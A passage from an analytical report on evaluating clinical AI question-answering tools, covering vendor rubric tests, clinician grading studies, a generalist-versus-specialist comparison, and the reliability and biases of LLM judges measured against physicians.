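UpToDate's physician editors write and maintain its rubrics. Dardas and colleagues include a mock rubric for the question of when to give blood thinners to a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke. Blood thinners make clots less likely but bleeding more likely, so a good answer must address both risks.

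| What the answer should contain | Importance | Impact if wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds for men and women on CHA2DS2-VASc, a score that adds up a patient's risk factors for stroke | Tier 1 | Higher |
| An assessment of bleeding risk | Tier 1 | Higher |
| That all patients receive blood thinners after cardioversion, an electric shock that restores normal rhythm | Tier 1 | Higher |
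| That this treatment must last 4–6 weeks | Tier 2 | Lower |
| That doctors no longer use CHADS2, an older score | Tier 3 | Lower |

Suppose one answer leaves out bleeding risk and another leaves out the remark about the older score. Each meets four of the five criteria, so a simple count gives both 80%. But only the first could lead a doctor to overlook a patient's risk of bleeding, and the tiers let the company distinguish it from the second.

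A rubric also makes omissions easier to find, because a grader only has to check for each item on the list. Clinical experts have already decided what belongs on the list, so software can do much of the grading.

The list contains only what its author thought of, so an error on a point that no criterion mentions may go unnoticed. It also holds every answer to one view of good practice. If another country's guidelines used the same stroke-risk threshold for both sexes, an answer that followed them could fail the first criterion.

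Developers can reduce this dependence on one author by consulting more widely. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a general scoring guide for healthcare AI that was drafted from 69 publications, then revised after an expert panel and a pilot. Graders can use such a guide to check for omissions, but someone still has to know that an answer about atrial fibrillation should mention bleeding.

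### What the 99.9% leaves out

In its most recent evaluation, Wolters Kluwer tested UpToDate Expert AI on 1,669 questions with more than 15,000 criteria, or about nine per question. Dardas and colleagues report that the tool "provided clinically aligned information for 99.9% of assessed criteria." If each failure were in a different answer, about one answer in 110 would contain a failure.

They do not define "clinically aligned" or say which criteria counted as assessed. They report omissions separately, which suggests that the 99.9% covers only information that appeared in the answers. If so, an answer that gave the right stroke thresholds but never mentioned bleeding would count as perfectly aligned. That would be a large gap, because PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that omissions caused most of the harm in that study's tests.

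Alignment also means agreement with UpToDate. The company says this part of its evaluation tests whether an answer is faithful to its own clinical content and standards. A high score shows that the tool reproduces what UpToDate's experts think, but not that the experts are right or that doctors who read the answers treat patients better.

For omissions, Wolters Kluwer compared its tool with two general-purpose LLMs, which Dardas and colleagues do not name. Both had a rate of omission "15% higher" than Expert AI's, a statistically significant difference that they translate into one additional error for every seven questions. They do not give the rates themselves, and the 15% has two possible meanings:

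- If it means 15 percentage points, then about one more answer in seven from the general models had an omission. Expert AI's own rate could still be 2% or 40%.
- If it means 15% more omissions in relative terms, one extra omission per seven answers implies that Expert AI itself leaves out roughly one expected item in every answer.

A hospital deciding how closely its pharmacists should check the tool would need to know which is true.

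Wolters Kluwer wrote the source articles, the rubrics and the report. The test is useful for checking whether the company's tool reproduces its content, but it is much weaker as a comparison with other tools, because a tool that retrieves UpToDate's articles has an advantage when UpToDate's editors decide what a good answer contains. The company also left out rival clinical products, saying that their terms of use restrict such comparisons, so a doctor can't use the results to judge whether Expert AI or OpenEvidence is better.

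### Claims from outside the source text

Grounding does not fully prevent a model from using what it learned in training. Wolters Kluwer calls such material "model knowledge" and tests for it separately by breaking answers into claims and checking whether each came from UpToDate's text. In answers to 1,066 questions, the test flagged 608 of 15,681 claims, or 3.9%.

Some of these were false alarms. In trials of the test itself, Wolters Kluwer found a background noise rate of 1–4%. Subtracting the noise gives a rough estimate of how many claims really came from outside:

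outside claims ≈ flagged claims − noise rate × all claims

With 4% noise, the test would produce about 627 false alarms, more than the 608 claims it flagged, so there may have been no claims from outside the source text. With 1% noise, it would produce about 157 false alarms, leaving roughly 450 outside claims, or two for every five answers. Dardas and colleagues conclude that the system "operates true to its design," but the data fit hundreds of outside claims equally well. Both estimates would be too low if the test missed any outside claims.

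An outside claim may be correct. Dardas and colleagues give the example of a model correctly spelling out an unusual abbreviation. But UpToDate's editors have never reviewed such a claim, so it lacks the main safeguard of a grounded tool.

### Trying to provoke bad answers

Wolters Kluwer also has a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Specialists in clinical AI and experts in particular fields of medicine test each major release. They try complex cases, garbled questions and long conversations, looking for biased answers, lost context and answers drawn from the model's own knowledge. They also check whether the tool corrects mistakes in the question. For example, a red-teamer might describe a patient with kidney failure and ask for the ordinary dose of a drug, to see whether the tool flags the problem.

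These experts have more influence over what a tool does than most reviewers, because their findings can change every part of the system. Developers adjust the tool's behavior, editors correct articles if the problem lies there, and known risks go into new rubrics so that later versions are tested for them too.

By May 2026 the team had made more than 1,000 attempts over more than 200 hours, averaging about 12 minutes each. Dardas and colleagues do not say how many attempts succeeded or how dangerous the resulting answers were, so a reader cannot tell whether the team had nearly run out of problems to find or was still finding new ones every day.

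The paper also does not report a rate of harmful answers. After trying ways to detect harm at scale, the company concluded that experts measure it best. It was still developing an audit in which UpToDate's authors and section editors would look for potential harm in answers to users' questions.

### Forty-one clinicians grade ClinicalKey AI

*Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare* was posted in March 2025 on medRxiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It tested ClinicalKey AI, Elsevier's tool for answering clinical questions. Forty-one physicians and pharmacists rated the tool's answers for potential harm, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, and judged whether it had understood the question. The questions came from user logs, a benchmark and subject experts.

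The clinicians rated 95.5% of the answers correct and 94.4% helpful. Two answers (0.47%) received scores that indicated potential clinical harm, a count so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.7%. The clinicians completed their ratings for only 426 of the tool's 614 evaluable answers. If the other 188 included more of the difficult cases, the true error rate could be higher.

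Two clinicians rated each answer separately and reached consensus in 60.6% of evaluations; a third decided the rest. How much the two disagreed depends on what counted as consensus. If they had to give the same score on all five dimensions, they could have agreed about 90% of the time on each one and still matched on only 60% of answers. Either way, a single expert's rating would have been an unreliable basis for approving an answer. The clinicians also had difficulty agreeing on harm, the dimension where a wrong rating matters most.

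More specific criteria may help graders agree. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* cites evidence that detailed rubrics produce more agreement than traditional scales. In its own reliability study, eight clinicians used written descriptions of each score to grade AI-generated reports on intensive-care patients, and their agreement was 0.836, where 1 is perfect. But broad ratings, such as whether an answer could hurt someone, let clinicians object to dangers that nobody put in the rubric.

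Elsevier was also testing its own product. It recruited the 41 clinicians, according to its article *AI evaluation in clinical decision support*. Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems can assess the safety of clinical AI tools*, which ClinicalKey AI sponsored, appears to describe the same test and promotes a whitepaper that calls the clinicians "independent reviewers." They did work independently of one another, but a hospital buyer would probably think the phrase meant they were independent of Elsevier.

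The company's announcement, *Elsevier Unveils Rigorous Evaluation Framework to Mitigate Risk* (2025), also described the two worrying answers differently, saying that the clinicians had flagged 0.47% of answers "for potential improvements." Hospital staff who read only the announcement would not learn that the figure was about harm to patients.

A buyer also cannot compare ClinicalKey AI's 95.5% with Expert AI's 99.9%, because Elsevier's figure is a percentage of whole answers and Wolters Kluwer's is a percentage of individual criteria. An answer with one error among nine criteria would lower Elsevier's figure much more than Wolters Kluwer's.

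### Do specialized sources give better answers?

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models beat clinical tools built on expert-written sources, the opposite of what one would expect if such sources make answers better. The study compared UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* presented the result as a challenge to the value of specialized tools.

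In the study described in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the team first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks. MedQA has questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which OpenAI developed, uses rubrics written by physicians. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. The general-purpose models did better on both benchmarks.

Peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. The team then added 100 questions based on real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 judged each answer on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which tool had written it, and the general-purpose models again did better.

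The vendors reacted angrily. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and accused Oermann's team of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power their own AI product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by the results. If the company's account is accurate, readers should have known about the request, but the request would not explain why physicians who could not see the tools' names preferred the answers from general-purpose tools.

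OpenEvidence's other main complaint, which Kucharski also recounts in *Benchmark bickering*, was that the benchmark questions had leaked into the models' training data. This is a serious weakness in the MedQA and HealthBench results, and the peer reviewers had raised it too. It is much less of a problem for the 100 physician questions, which the team has not released in full. A month before the study came out, Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026) had warned against relying on benchmarks, so the company's skepticism was not just a response to losing.

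But because the questions were kept private, UpToDate objected that the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. The researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample questions. Publishing all 100 would let others repeat the test, but developers could then train future models on them. Wolters Kluwer's own evaluation has the same problem, since its May paper includes one mock rubric and none of the 1,669 questions with their results.

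Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that general-purpose models' more fluent and conversational writing gives them an advantage when physicians rank whole answers. Still, she and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical research and education center, considered the physician questions the most compelling part of the study.

Tests set by different people had different winners. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat general-purpose models, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

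| Comparison | Who set the questions | Who judged the answers | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer's rubric test | UpToDate's physician editors | Automated grading calibrated by experts | UpToDate Expert AI |
| *Nature Medicine*, benchmarks | Developers of public benchmarks | Three AI models | General-purpose models |
| *Nature Medicine*, physician questions | The NYU Langone team, from real queries | Physicians who could not see the tools' names | General-purpose models |
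| Later preprint | Researchers working with OpenEvidence | Physicians paid by OpenEvidence, who also judged blind | OpenEvidence |

This pattern could arise without cheating, because people who write a test tend to ask about what they consider important, and a company builds its product around the same priorities. Of the four comparisons, the one with physician questions deserves the most weight because the judging was blind and neither vendor ran it, though it is a single test of 100 questions.

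It is also out of date. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) pointed out that the researchers tested the tools in autumn 2025 and February 2026, and called the paper obsolete on arrival. By September, OpenEvidence was comparing a new model, Darwin, with newer rivals. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. Those rivals missed two to six questions each, so the test no longer reveals much about which model is better.

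Only three months earlier, OpenEvidence had attacked Oermann's team for using MedQA. It did note with its own results that such benchmarks test a model alone, whereas doctors use these tools to support their own judgment.

Other results are more favorable to expert-written content. AMBOSS, a clinical tool that uses curated medical content, ranked first on NOHARM, a benchmark of potentially harmful recommendations. For the benchmark, experts made 12,747 judgments of 4,249 possible clinical actions, an average of three per action. iatroX's *AMBOSS Ranked First in the NOHARM Clinical-AI Benchmark* suggests that curated sources contributed to AMBOSS's low rate of severe errors. iatroX sells a competing tool, so it had little reason to flatter AMBOSS, but a ranking of finished products cannot show whether AMBOSS did well because of its sources or its underlying model.

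Developers can also combine a strong model with expert-written text. Google's AMIE has one AI agent that talks with the patient and another that checks the case against medical guidelines. In a study with actors as patients, reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases, against 72% for primary care physicians, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The study partly measured how closely each plan followed guidelines, which the second agent was there to ensure. The comparison with physicians also does not show how AMIE would have done without the guidelines.

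To isolate the value of expert-written text, researchers would have to give the same model the same unpublished questions with and without the text. Clinicians who had not written the text would then grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

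## Whether automated checks can replace expert graders

Having clinicians grade AI answers is slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a project in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about hospital stays against the patients' records. It also describes a study in which physicians took around ten minutes to grade a summary of a patient's record, while an LLM judge took 22 seconds.

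The saving is worthwhile only if the judge's grades roughly match those the physicians would have given. Recent findings on this conflict, and two studies that used the same model as judge got opposite results.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the text to grade and grading instructions, and returns a verdict in a fixed format. For the enoxaparin question, the text would be the doctor's question and the tool's answer. A developer can add a rubric, the source passages or an expert's reference answer to the prompt. Without any of these, the judge can check the dose only against what it learned in training.

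*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of judging. In pointwise judging, the model scores one text on one criterion, such as how succinct a radiology summary is on a scale from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it compares two texts and picks the better one. In pass-or-fail judging, it decides whether a text contains a defined violation, such as a clinical error. Pass-or-fail judging is closest to a safety filter and resembles the task in MEDEC, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and correcting errors in clinical notes.

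*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a short grading prompt for pairwise judging. The prompt assigns the model the role of an expert US physician and gives it a question and two answers labelled A and B. The model compares the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness, choosing one of five options for each, from "Answer A is much better" to "Answer B is much better." It returns only the ratings, without reasons, so if it rates the answer with the wrong dose higher, nobody can see why.

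HealthBench (May 2025) uses an LLM judge to decide which criteria written by physicians an answer meets. The physicians' views affect every score, but the physicians do not have to read the answers. Later researchers reused HealthBench questions with other grading methods, including direct comparisons by specialists and a panel of judges from competing companies.

LLM judges have known biases. One is position bias, in which the verdict depends on the order of the texts. Pakull and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of discharge summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. Depending on the model, the judges changed their verdict on 17% to 34% of the items. Another known bias is self-preference, in which a judge gives higher marks to text from its own model or company. Judges also tend to reward fluent writing, even when its content is wrong.

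### What an agreement figure can hide

Researchers usually test an automated judge by having it grade texts that experts have already graded and counting how often it agrees with them. Suppose experts and a judge each label 1,000 answers from a dosing tool as harmful or safe.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Judge: safe | 30 | 940 | 970 |
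| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, the share of answers that get the same label from the automated judge and the expert graders, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. But the judge flagged only 10 of the 40 harmful answers, so its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags, is 25%. A program that labelled every answer safe would have a higher raw agreement of 96% without flagging any harmful answers.

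Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts label 4% of the answers harmful and the judge labels 3% harmful. If they assigned their labels at random at these rates, they would agree on "harmful" in 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12% of cases and on "safe" in 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12%, for a total chance agreement of 93.24%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a scale that Pakull and colleagues use for a similar statistic, 0.26 counts as "fair."

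A program that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) saw a less extreme version of this in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, where they trained a judge to grade consultation notes. When they left out a step that balanced high and low scores in the training examples, the judge drifted towards the most common scores. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

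Kappa is a poor measure of safety because, in its basic form, it counts a missed overdose and a false alarm as equally bad. In the audit by Pakull and colleagues, the automated judge that found the most clinical errors had the lowest agreement with the experts, 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa, because it also raised many false alarms. Sensitivity ignores false alarms, so a judge that flags every answer scores 100%. A hospital needs to know both how many harmful answers a judge misses and how many safe ones it flags.

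### Errors that judges let through

Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges at a German university hospital. Hospitals can run such models on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. In the pass-or-fail test, the judges checked 710 sections of letters that an LLM had written to explain a cancer board's recommendations to patients. Two oncologists had already marked the errors in these sections, and the judges had to find the errors that either oncologist considered major or critical.

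The best setup missed 10.2% of these errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), and the worst missed 87%. The researchers picked the best setup after seeing how all of them performed, so a hospital that chose one in advance could do much worse.

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges only on answers known to be bad. Two models worked through rare diagnostic cases, with more and more of the important clues removed. The study used 142 of their outputs, which human raters had scored at 0.25 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Four LLM judges, each given the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, then graded these outputs. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

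GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of the failures, a small DeepSeek model 56.7% and a small Llama model 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, approved all 138 failures for which it returned a valid score. In one case, a model's reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. Human raters gave the diagnosis zero, while automated judges gave it full marks.

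Good writing may explain some of these approvals, since a judge may give credit to a long, orderly explanation even when its conclusion is wrong. When the cases had the fewest clues left, the raters scored diagnostic precision at only 0.453 but GPT-4o-mini's communication at 0.881.

The four judges were all small models, so the results are only weak evidence of how the strongest models would do. Two of the four human raters were interns rather than licensed physicians. The test contained only failures, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini rejected half of them because it recognized the errors or because it grades harshly in general.

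It is harder to check whether a model noticed that it lacked the information to answer than to check whether its diagnosis was right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested this by cutting off the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and having four models reply. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or avoid a firm conclusion. Four judges, one from each company that made the models, graded the replies.

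The automated judges rated 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies as appropriate. One independent clinician accepted only 52%, but a second accepted 70%, which is within the judges' range, so it is unclear whether the judges were too lenient. A majority of three human raters accepted 54%, but Afrasyab was one of the three.

Of the 33 different messages behind the sample, 24 were cut off in the middle of a word, and 14 could still be answered. Afrasyab checked whether these flaws had exaggerated the result by looking only at the 28 replies to clinical questions that truly lacked necessary information. The gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. Judges may therefore be weakest where a doctor most needs the tool to indicate that it can't answer, but Afrasyab also decided which messages belonged in this group, so another team should repeat the test.

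### Scores and rankings

In the German audit, replacing the expert panel with a well-performing judge moved 57.2% of the pointwise ratings to a different category.

That sounds worse than it is, because a move from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale counts as a change, and a single expert would often differ from the panel too. The researchers' human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points for summaries of medical reports and 0.82 for summaries of nursing notes. Most judges did about as well as this benchmark on the nursing summaries, but all of them did significantly worse on the report summaries.

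The direction of the errors is a bigger concern. The judge rated summaries as more succinct, easier to understand and more accurate than the experts did, but as less thorough. On the report summaries, the share of items whose accuracy it overrated was 63.8 percentage points higher than the share it underrated. Random errors would mostly cancel out when a developer averaged many scores, but these would not. A hospital that relied on these scores would think its summaries were more accurate than its own experts believed.

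The automated judge had a different bias when it compared summaries in pairs. Experts preferred discharge summaries written by doctors in 84.6% of comparisons and those written by an LLM in 7.4%. The judge preferred the LLM's summaries in 33.7% of comparisons, and it picked a different winner from the experts in 41.7%.

One of the judges had written the summaries, but other judges favored them even more strongly, so the bias was not simply a model recognizing its own work. Pakull and colleagues think that judges reward stylistic features common in LLM text. If so, choosing a judge from a different company would not remove the bias.

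Feng and colleagues, in the preprint where OpenEvidence beat general-purpose models, also compared AI judges with specialists. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. Three of the models that had supplied answers (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) then judged the same pairs.

The judges generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence's answers were best but ranked the other tools differently. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs match as differ. The averages across the five criteria were:

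| Judge | Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the specialists' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the first if there are no ties, and random guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.5 did worse than that partly because it rated its own answers highly, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The specialists put OpenEvidence first on every criterion. GPT-5.5 can't have done the same, because that alone would have put half of the pairs in the right order.

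These correlations are low partly because some of the tools were nearly tied. On accuracy, the specialists preferred Claude's and Gemini's answers almost exactly as often as the alternatives, so different specialists could easily have ranked those two in the opposite order. The judges also used minimal reasoning and had no examples, so a better setup might have improved their performance.

OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey, but the authors declare no affiliation with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which tool was which. The company's role and the low completion rate (149 of the 12,000 physicians contacted) are both reasons for caution about OpenEvidence's win. The company's role matters less for the comparison between specialists and judges, because OpenEvidence had little to gain from low correlations.

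The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Afrasyab also found that judges were more generous to models from their own company, after allowing for each judge's overall leniency. The p-value was 0.04, but four judges and four models can be matched in only 24 ways, so the test could not have produced a much lower value. For GPT-5.5, self-preference raised the chance of a favorable verdict by about 10 percentage points. Leaving out each company's own judge changed which model seemed least prone to overconfident replies. Afrasyab also cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that self-preference persists when judges apply objective criteria and can shift HealthBench-type scores by several points. Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference on four grading tasks and found no consistent pattern.

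### Where judges match clinicians

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer to a question about a patient's records substantially agreed with a clinician's reference answer. Physicians then checked a sample of 100 verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the stricter of two physicians was close to perfect (kappa = 0.957), but this does not show that it would have matched the more lenient one.

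The same model, GPT-4o-mini, approved nearly half of the failures in CLExEval. It was given the correct answer in both studies, but the tasks differed. In Basu's study, it only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. In CLExEval, it had to grade a long chain of reasoning on seven dimensions, including communication. A developer therefore learns very little from reading that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable or unreliable judge without knowing what it was judging.

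Basu also used LLMs to sort questions by the number of reasoning steps they required. Claude matched the majority of three physicians on 47 of 50 questions, with a kappa of 0.916, while the physicians' average kappa with one another was 0.487. GPT-4o did much worse, with a kappa of 0.311. The result shows that a model can sometimes apply a written definition more consistently than physicians do, although sorting questions is a different task from grading answers.

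*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated judges did well on a much more sensitive subject. VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and LLMs playing users with different levels of risk. Three clinicians and an automated judge rated each conversation using the same detailed form, which covered whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

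Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the results were stable when the researchers used other models as judges. The 0.81 covers all the rating categories together, so it does not measure the share of dangerous replies that the judge caught.

The clinicians trained together before the study, received feedback during it, and used a form that broke the rating into 30 specific items. All of them worked for Spring Health, a mental health company where some of the authors also work. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so the judge may do worse on conversations with real people in distress.

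Buckley and colleagues offer the broadest comparison. Their GRAND-ROUNDS collection has 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from clinicians and AI models. On five of its tasks, the researchers compared how often models agreed with the physicians to how often the physicians agreed with one another.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best general-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grading consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
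| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table shows only the best judge for each task. That judge equalled the physicians on the first three tasks and fell short on the other two, so no model matched them on all five. The models also differed widely on structured diagnostic reasoning, where Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. The definition of agreement was generous for the emergency cases and the diagnostic puzzles, where two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5.

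The researchers then trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On the diagnostic puzzles, its agreement with the physicians rose from 82% to 92%, and it matched them on three of the five tasks. It also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies without any new human grading. This is a notable shift for Rodman, Zwaan and Manrai, who co-wrote a 2025 article titled "When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way."

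PrecepTron does not remove the need for experts, because it learns to grade as a particular group of physicians did. If they were too lenient, it will be too. It also inherits the faults of their rubrics. The researchers gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each diagnostic puzzle, and PrecepTron marked 42% of its answers correct, because the rubric accepted any list of ten possible diagnoses that included the right one. The researchers suspect that such rubrics may reward good guesses. A physician using the same rubric would presumably have given similar scores.

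Automated judges can also find errors that people miss. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o graded answers to 94 medical questions and caught mistakes that a human reviewer had overlooked, such as answers that included drugs that are not for asthma. It also cut the clinician's work from about six hours to 35 minutes. But only one person had reviewed the answers, and Genovese and colleagues give examples rather than a count, so it isn't clear how often this happened or how many errors GPT-4o missed.

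The software VeriFact offers firmer evidence because it has a narrow job, which is to check whether a patient's record supports statements about that patient. Pakull and colleagues report that it agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. VeriFact's main weakness is that it often marks doctors' statements as unsupported, because doctors know things about their patients that nobody has written down.

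### When experts disagree

All these comparisons treat the experts' verdict as the right answer, but experts often disagree. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians who compared the same pair of answers were within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, but on a five-point scale that often happens by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify, so no judge could have agreed closely with all of them.

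Many researchers compare the automated judge with the experts' majority verdict, but that gives the judge an advantage. Suppose three clinicians and a judge each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

- Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.
- The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, because two clinicians can outvote one who is mistaken.
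- The judge agrees with the majority in about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases.

The judge seems to outperform the clinicians, 74% to 68%, even though it is exactly as good as each of them. An effect of this size could explain why the VERA-MH judge scored 0.81 and the clinicians 0.77. It probably can't explain all of the gap between 0.916 and 0.487 in Basu's sorting task. A fairer test would leave out one clinician at a time and compare both that clinician and the judge with the remaining clinicians.

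Pakull and colleagues report that automated judges' pointwise scores are less reliable on cases where the experts all agree, and warn that clinicians will be most inclined to trust a judge on those cases. Their finding depends on the measure. They compared the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores, and this method penalizes any difference more heavily when the experts are unanimous. By the simpler measure of average error, the judges did slightly better on the unanimous cases.

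Disagreement between graders can also be informative. The two independent clinicians in Afrasyab's study accepted 52% and 70% of the same replies, presumably because they had different ideas of how cautious a tool should be. A hospital has to decide how cautious it wants the tool to be before it can say whether an automated judge is too lenient. If it trains the judge on one lenient physician's scores, it has adopted that physician's standard without discussing it.

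### Why the results differ so much

The criterion probably matters most. Genovese and colleagues summarize a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions and clinicians graded the same answers. The average share of verdicts that matched varied widely:

| What the judges assessed | Match with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
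| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The highest figures are partly due to easy material, since few of the answers had serious problems and a judge could score well by finding nothing wrong. But the researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. The judges were much worse at noticing missing content, and one model matched the clinicians on this only 13% of the time. In the dosing example, such a judge would probably flag a claim that enoxaparin is safe at any dose, but might not flag an answer that left out kidney disease.

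A rubric like UpToDate's can help with omissions, but more detailed instructions do not always improve a judge's grades. When Pakull and colleagues added the written definitions that human raters had used in training, every judge's pointwise scores got worse. Examples of graded texts improved most judges' scores. For finding errors, the definitions helped four of the six judges, and the effect of examples ranged from a gain of 17 percentage points to a loss of 15. No type of prompt improved any judge on all three kinds of task, so a developer has to test each combination of prompt, judge and task.

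The choice of model also makes a large difference, but its effect is hard to predict. Medical training did not help in either of the studies that tested it. MedGemma, Google's medical model, had the lowest error detection in the German audit, and HuatuoGPT-o1 approved every failure in CLExEval. Both models are fairly small, which may explain their poor results. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. With the same prompt, one large model found 90% of the errors in the cancer letters, while its reasoning version found 62% but raised fewer false alarms. Stronger models may do better, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the judges whose results differed from specialists' rankings and from the stricter clinician's view of missing information.

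Language may be another factor. Pakull and colleagues cite evidence that judges are less consistent outside English, and the more favorable studies they discuss used English texts. But they did not test their judges on English versions of the German documents, so their results could equally reflect the models they chose or the habits of one hospital. Even so, a German hospital should not assume that a judge validated in English will work in German.

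### Whether experts are better at judging harm

Wolters Kluwer lets software apply its rubrics but relies on experts to measure harm. It published no rate of harmful answers, so readers have little evidence for judging this choice.

The independent evidence partly supports the company. In the study by Diekmann and colleagues, judges matched clinicians less often on harm than on factual accuracy, and even the best judge in the German audit missed a tenth of the serious errors. But the clinicians who graded ClinicalKey AI also had trouble agreeing on harm. Both the clinicians and the judge did much better in VERA-MH, where specialists had first spelled out what a harmful reply looks like. This suggests that a detailed definition of harm may matter as much as whether a person or a model applies it, at least for a danger as specific as suicide. Writing such a definition for every way a medical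 answer can go wrong would be much harder.

It is also hard for an automated judge to beat experts in these studies, because it is scored against the experts' verdicts. If a judge flags a dangerous dose that every expert overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm unless somebody checks it. The GPT-4o judge got credit for spotting the wrong asthma drugs only because the researchers reviewed the disagreements. To find out whether judges or experts recognize harm better, researchers would need to look at patient outcomes, which none of the comparisons above used, or at least have a second panel examine every case where judge and experts differ.

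Pakull and colleagues recommend using judges to compare versions of a tool and to flag outputs that a clinician should read, but not using them alone. A clinician who reads only the flagged outputs will not catch the errors that the judge misses. If the dosing tool gave 50 harmful answers in a year and the pharmacist saw only the answers flagged by a judge with a 10% miss rate, she would not see about five of the harmful ones.

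## Deciding which outputs an expert sees

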